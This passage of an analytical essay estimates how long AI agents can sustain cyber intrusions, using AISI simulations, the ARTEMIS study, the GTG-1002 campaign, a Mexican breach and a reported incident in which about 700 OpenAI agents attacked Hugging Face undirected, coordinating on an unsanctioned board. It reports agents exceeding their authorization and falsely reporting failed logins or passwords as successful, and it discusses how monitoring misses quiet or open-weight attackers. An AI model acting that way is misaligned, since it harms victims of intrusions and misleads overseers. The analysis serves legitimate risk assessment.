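The simulation's biggest omission is the risk of discovery. It has no active defenders or defensive tools, and the agent is not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access. The simulated attack also has no multi-day gaps, so the agent never has to return after a week and find out which passwords have changed.

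The simulation does test whether an agent can keep making progress in a long run. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt, about five times the length of the vending-machine runs, and the average number of completed steps was still rising at the limit. That is encouraging for an attacker, but the count cannot fall, so an agent that became confused after step 20 would still be credited with 20 steps.

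When an agent gets stuck, the cause is hard to identify. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, notes that the agent may lack the skill for one step or may be unable to sustain a long plan. Only the second would be a failure of coherence. By then GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 were nearly completing the full simulation, according to The Decoder, so it may soon be too easy to test the strongest models. The simulations still had no defenders.

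### The trend in cyber task length

AISI uses a separate set of smaller exercises to track a time horizon for cyber tasks, at an 80% success rate instead of METR's usual 50%. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. The later estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months if any one model is left out.

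Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted. AISI doesn't know whether they belong to a new, faster trend, partly because it has too few long exercises to tell. The longest takes a person 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, even though AISI limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens. If the trend continued, going from 12-hour tasks to 60-hour tasks would take about 11 months at 4.7 months per doubling, or about 19 months at eight months per doubling.

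The two kinds of test give different results for the same model. Suppose Mythos Preview's true success rate on 12-hour exercises were 95%. If it failed at a constant rate per hour, it would have about a 92% chance of finishing a 20-hour task. But it finished the 20-hour simulation at most 60% of the time, even with 40 times as many tokens available. Both samples are small, but the gap suggests that linking work together across a network is harder than the number of hours implies. A cyber time horizon measured on self-contained exercises therefore probably overstates how well a model would do in an intrusion.

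### AI agents beside professional testers

In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) had ten professionals and several AI agents search a live university network of about 8,000 machines for security flaws, with the university's permission. The researchers asked the professionals to work for at least ten hours and gave them access for four days, so the requested minimum was an active share of about 10%.

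The best agent was a version of ARTEMIS, software the researchers had built to coordinate several AI models. It ran for 16 hours, and the researchers scored only the first ten. It reported 11 flaws, of which nine were genuine, and beat nine of the ten professionals on a score that combined severity with technical difficulty. Another version, which used only OpenAI's GPT-5, also reported 11 flaws, of which six were genuine, and beat half the professionals.

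GPT-5 also took part inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, where it marked the task complete in under 20 minutes. In ARTEMIS, whenever the model marked its work complete, the software summarised the work, cleared the model's memory and started a new session. How long the model ran therefore depended heavily on the software around it. Each new session began with a summary and an instruction to continue, which is similar to how an intruder would resume after a gap, except that the network had no time to change.

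Running time can also understate the amount of work when agents run in parallel, as elapsed time can for a human team. ARTEMIS ran an average of 2.8 subordinate agents at once. If that average held throughout, the ten scored hours included about 28 agent-hours of work.

Some of the agents' mistakes would matter more in a long campaign. ARTEMIS reported logins as successful when they had failed. It also tended to submit a minor flaw and move on, once missing a much more serious one on the same machine. It had trouble with graphical interfaces, which helps explain why it missed a flaw that 80% of the professionals found. One professional made a similar mistake, noting a vulnerable server as worth a later look and never going back to it.

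The study also measured the professionals' hands-on-keyboard time, based on typing within a three-minute window. This time did not correlate with success. Some people started a scan and came back for the results, and the top scorer had done a lot of reconnaissance before the clock started. Even properly recorded keyboard hours can be a poor guide to how much an intruder achieves.

Lin and colleagues acknowledge that real penetration tests usually last a week or two, and that the university's IT staff knew about the test and let through actions they would normally have blocked. The results are therefore evidence that an agent can do 10 to 16 hours of useful work on a real network, but not that it could do so unnoticed.

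The GPT-5 version of ARTEMIS cost about $18 an hour to run. Running it without a break for 122 days would cost about $53,000, so a well-funded spy could afford to keep an agent running that long. But somebody might notice an agent that was active the whole time.

### Why there is no fixed exchange rate between human and machine hours

An analyst who knows how long an AI system ran might multiply that time by a speed-up factor to estimate human-equivalent hours. Mayoral-Vilches, Rass and colleagues (2026) report a seemingly suitable factor in *Towards Cybersecurity Superintelligence*. Their own tool spent 31 hours on 54 security exercises that took people 355 hours, making it about 11 times as fast.

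The speed-up comes mostly from the easiest exercises. On those rated "very easy", the tool took 18 minutes and people took 237 hours. On the two hardest levels combined, the tool took 15 hours and people took about 13.

The 237 hours are suspicious, because even if all 54 exercises had been very easy, people would have averaged more than four hours on each. Some of the human times may be elapsed times, which include hours when nobody was working. Without the very easy exercises, the totals are 31 hours for the tool and 118 for people, which makes the tool less than four times as fast.

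An analyst converting AI running time into human hours should therefore use a range of speed-ups that includes no speed-up. Ten hours of AI work could equal hundreds of human hours if spent on routine searching, but ten or fewer if spent on hard problems.

### GTG-1002

In September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002, which it believes was sponsored by the Chinese state. The group attacked about 30 organisations and got into a handful. Anthropic estimates that its Claude models did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and stepped in at "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points" per campaign, according to Anthropic's shorter account.

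Two examples in Anthropic's full report include times. In one, Claude spent 1 to 4 hours finding and exploiting a flaw and exploring the systems behind it, while the human operator spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing and approving the work. In the other, Claude spent 2 to 6 hours extracting and sorting a database, and the operator spent 5 to 20 minutes. In total, Claude ran for 3 to 10 hours and the operator spent 7 to 30 minutes. If the operator's shorter times went with Claude's shorter times, and the longer with the longer, the operator spent about 4% to 5% as much time as Claude.

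That is less than the 10% to 20% of total effort that Anthropic attributes to people, but the two figures cover different things. The minutes leave out the work of choosing targets and building the attack framework, the software that divided each operation into tasks and passed them to Claude.

In these examples, the AI worked for at most six hours before somebody checked the results. The checks mattered because Claude sometimes claimed to have passwords that didn't work, or presented public information as secret. ARTEMIS made a similar mistake with its failed logins. False claims like these could get into an agent's notes and mislead its later sessions.

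The campaign provides some evidence that an AI attacker can resume an interrupted operation. Claude kept its working context across sessions "spanning multiple days", and operators could use its written records to continue without reconstructing what had happened. But the model didn't do this alone, because the attackers' framework tracked progress between sessions. The group also seems to have passed its continuing access to other teams for sustained operations. If so, the AI did the intensive early work, and those teams took over the part that might have lasted months.

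Anthropic banned the accounts over about ten days as it identified them, so the campaign's length doesn't show how long the system could have kept going.

### One operator in Mexico

The best record of a person working with AI over several weeks comes from a breach of Mexican government bodies. Check Point Research (2026) reports that a single operator compromised nine agencies between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026. Researchers recovered records from the attacker's servers showing 1,088 prompts, 5,317 commands the AI executed, and 34 sessions.

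On average, the operator gave 32 prompts per session, and each prompt led to about five commands. These counts allow only a rough estimate of the hours worked. The operator would have worked about 36 hours if each prompt took two minutes, including time to read the results, and about 181 hours if each took ten. That is between 3% and 15% of the roughly 50 days (1,200 hours) that elapsed, similar to the share in many of the human-run intrusions.

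A person who needed one to five minutes to work out and run each of the 5,317 commands would have taken 89 to 443 hours in total, or 10 to 49 hours per agency. The minutes are guesses, as they were in the earlier calculation. But the per-agency range overlaps with the lower estimates for ransomware groups, so the AI's task at each agency probably wasn't much longer than a human crew's.

The 34 sessions may not match the definition of a session used for incident timelines. If a session here means one conversation with the AI, the operator could have returned to the same conversation several times.

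The length of the operation is also uncertain. Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026) put it at roughly a month, based on research by the Israeli company Gambit Security. For the same amount of work, a month would raise the active share to between 5% and 25%.

Mexico's tax authority and national electoral institute dismissed the reported breach, according to SC Media. If they are right, the count of nine agencies is too high, and the estimate of hours per successful break-in is too low. The prompts and commands would still record what the operator and the AI did, if the recovered files are genuine.

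Whatever the true count, the operator kept returning with new instructions, about 120 prompts for each agency, so the AI system was not pursuing a plan by itself for seven weeks.

### Hundreds of agents at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, without anyone directing the attack. Hugging Face dates the attack from 9 to 13 July, according to Fortune (2026). METR, which investigated the attack, instead describes it as lasting six days and involving about 700 agents, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

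The agents did the most serious damage quickly. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, they had administrator access to several of Hugging Face's groups of servers in under 13 hours. OpenAI didn't realise its own agents were responsible until 20 July, a week after the attack had ended. Measuring up to that date would more than double the length of the attack without adding any work to it.

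Hugging Face counted 17,600 actions, most of which failed. At one to five minutes each, they would take a person about 290 to 1,470 hours, but that is a bad estimate of the task's length because a skilled person would probably have made far fewer attempts. If a tenth as many had been enough, the total would be 29 to 147 hours.

The failures are useful evidence about recoverability. In the previous section's worked example, the attacker's chances depended heavily on whether a failed attempt did any harm. At Hugging Face, thousands of failures did not stop the agents. Most of the actions led nowhere, but Fortune wrote that together they "steadily carved a viable path". That approach suits an attack that needs to last only a few days, but a spy who wanted to stay for four months could hardly risk leaving thousands of failures for defenders to find.

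Dividing the actions among 700 agents gives about 25 each. The two counts come from different records, and some agents surely did much more than others, but the average isn't evidence that each agent carried out a long operation. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, or nearly 60 each. The board may have been a shared memory that let the group continue a plan even if individual agents stopped. If so, how long one agent can stay coherent may be the wrong thing to measure.

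The investigation also shows that outsiders can badly misjudge how many agents are involved in an attack. Earlier accounts had attributed this attack to one or two agents. METR (2026) visited OpenAI three times and received a fuller set of transcripts on the last visit because the earlier ones were incomplete.

According to CyberScoop, OpenAI traced the behaviour behind the attack to May, more than two months earlier. The behaviour emerged in the company's research environment that month, but this doesn't mean that any agent spent two months planning to attack Hugging Face.

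### Where the continuity came from

The table keeps the clocks apart. The human-equivalent figures for the last two cases depend on guesses about minutes per action.

| Case | Human-equivalent work | AI running time | Calendar time | Human involvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's simulated attack | 20 hours | Up to 100 million tokens | No multi-day gaps | Gave the agent its task and network access |
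| ARTEMIS on the university network | Comparable to about 10 hours by a professional | 16 hours, 10 of them scored | Less than a day | Set the task and watched |
| GTG-1002 | No estimate | 3–10 hours for two stages | At least several days | 4–6 decisions per campaign |
| Mexican agencies | 89–443 hours | Unknown | 4–7 weeks | 1,088 prompts |
| Hugging Face | 29–1,470 hours | Under 13 hours to gain administrator access | 5–6 days | Did not direct the attack |

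The case with the longest calendar time, in Mexico, also has the clearest record of a person deciding what to do next. The one real attack that ran without human direction ended in less than a week. GTG-1002 falls between the two: software preserved the plan from day to day, and people made the main decisions. The work in these cases was mostly short and intense, and its continuity came from people, software, or perhaps other agents, rather than from an AI system staying coherent for months.

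A sceptic could also doubt that AI-run intrusions matter much. Sophos verified no autonomous AI attack in its cases from the year to October 2025, only one fake video. Check Point Research notes that independent researchers disputed Anthropic's account of GTG-1002 because it included no technical details that others could check. Only Anthropic's monitoring had detected the activity.

Sophos' finding is compatible with GTG-1002, since a handful of break-ins at large companies and government agencies could easily be missing from a caseload made up mostly of small firms. The finding is still some evidence that AI-run intrusions were rare among ordinary victims in that period, though attackers' use of AI is hard to prove.

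After the events of 2026, it is no longer reasonable to argue that AI agents can't carry out a real intrusion without somebody directing each stage. The Mexican case is documented by records from the attacker's own servers. For the Hugging Face attack, the company published dates and a count of actions, OpenAI published a technical report, and METR examined transcripts. But an attack that lasted less than a week and made thousands of failed attempts doesn't show that AI agents can keep an intrusion going quietly for months.

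However, the lack of a months-long case is weaker evidence than it seems, because a patient AI attacker would be harder to find than 700 noisy ones. Dwell-time statistics miss the quietest spies for the same reason. The records may also get worse. Anthropic could describe GTG-1002 because the attackers were using its service, but anyone can download an open-weight model and run it where no developer can monitor its use. In July 2026, AISI found that the best open-weight models trailed the leading closed ones by only four to seven months on its cyber tests.
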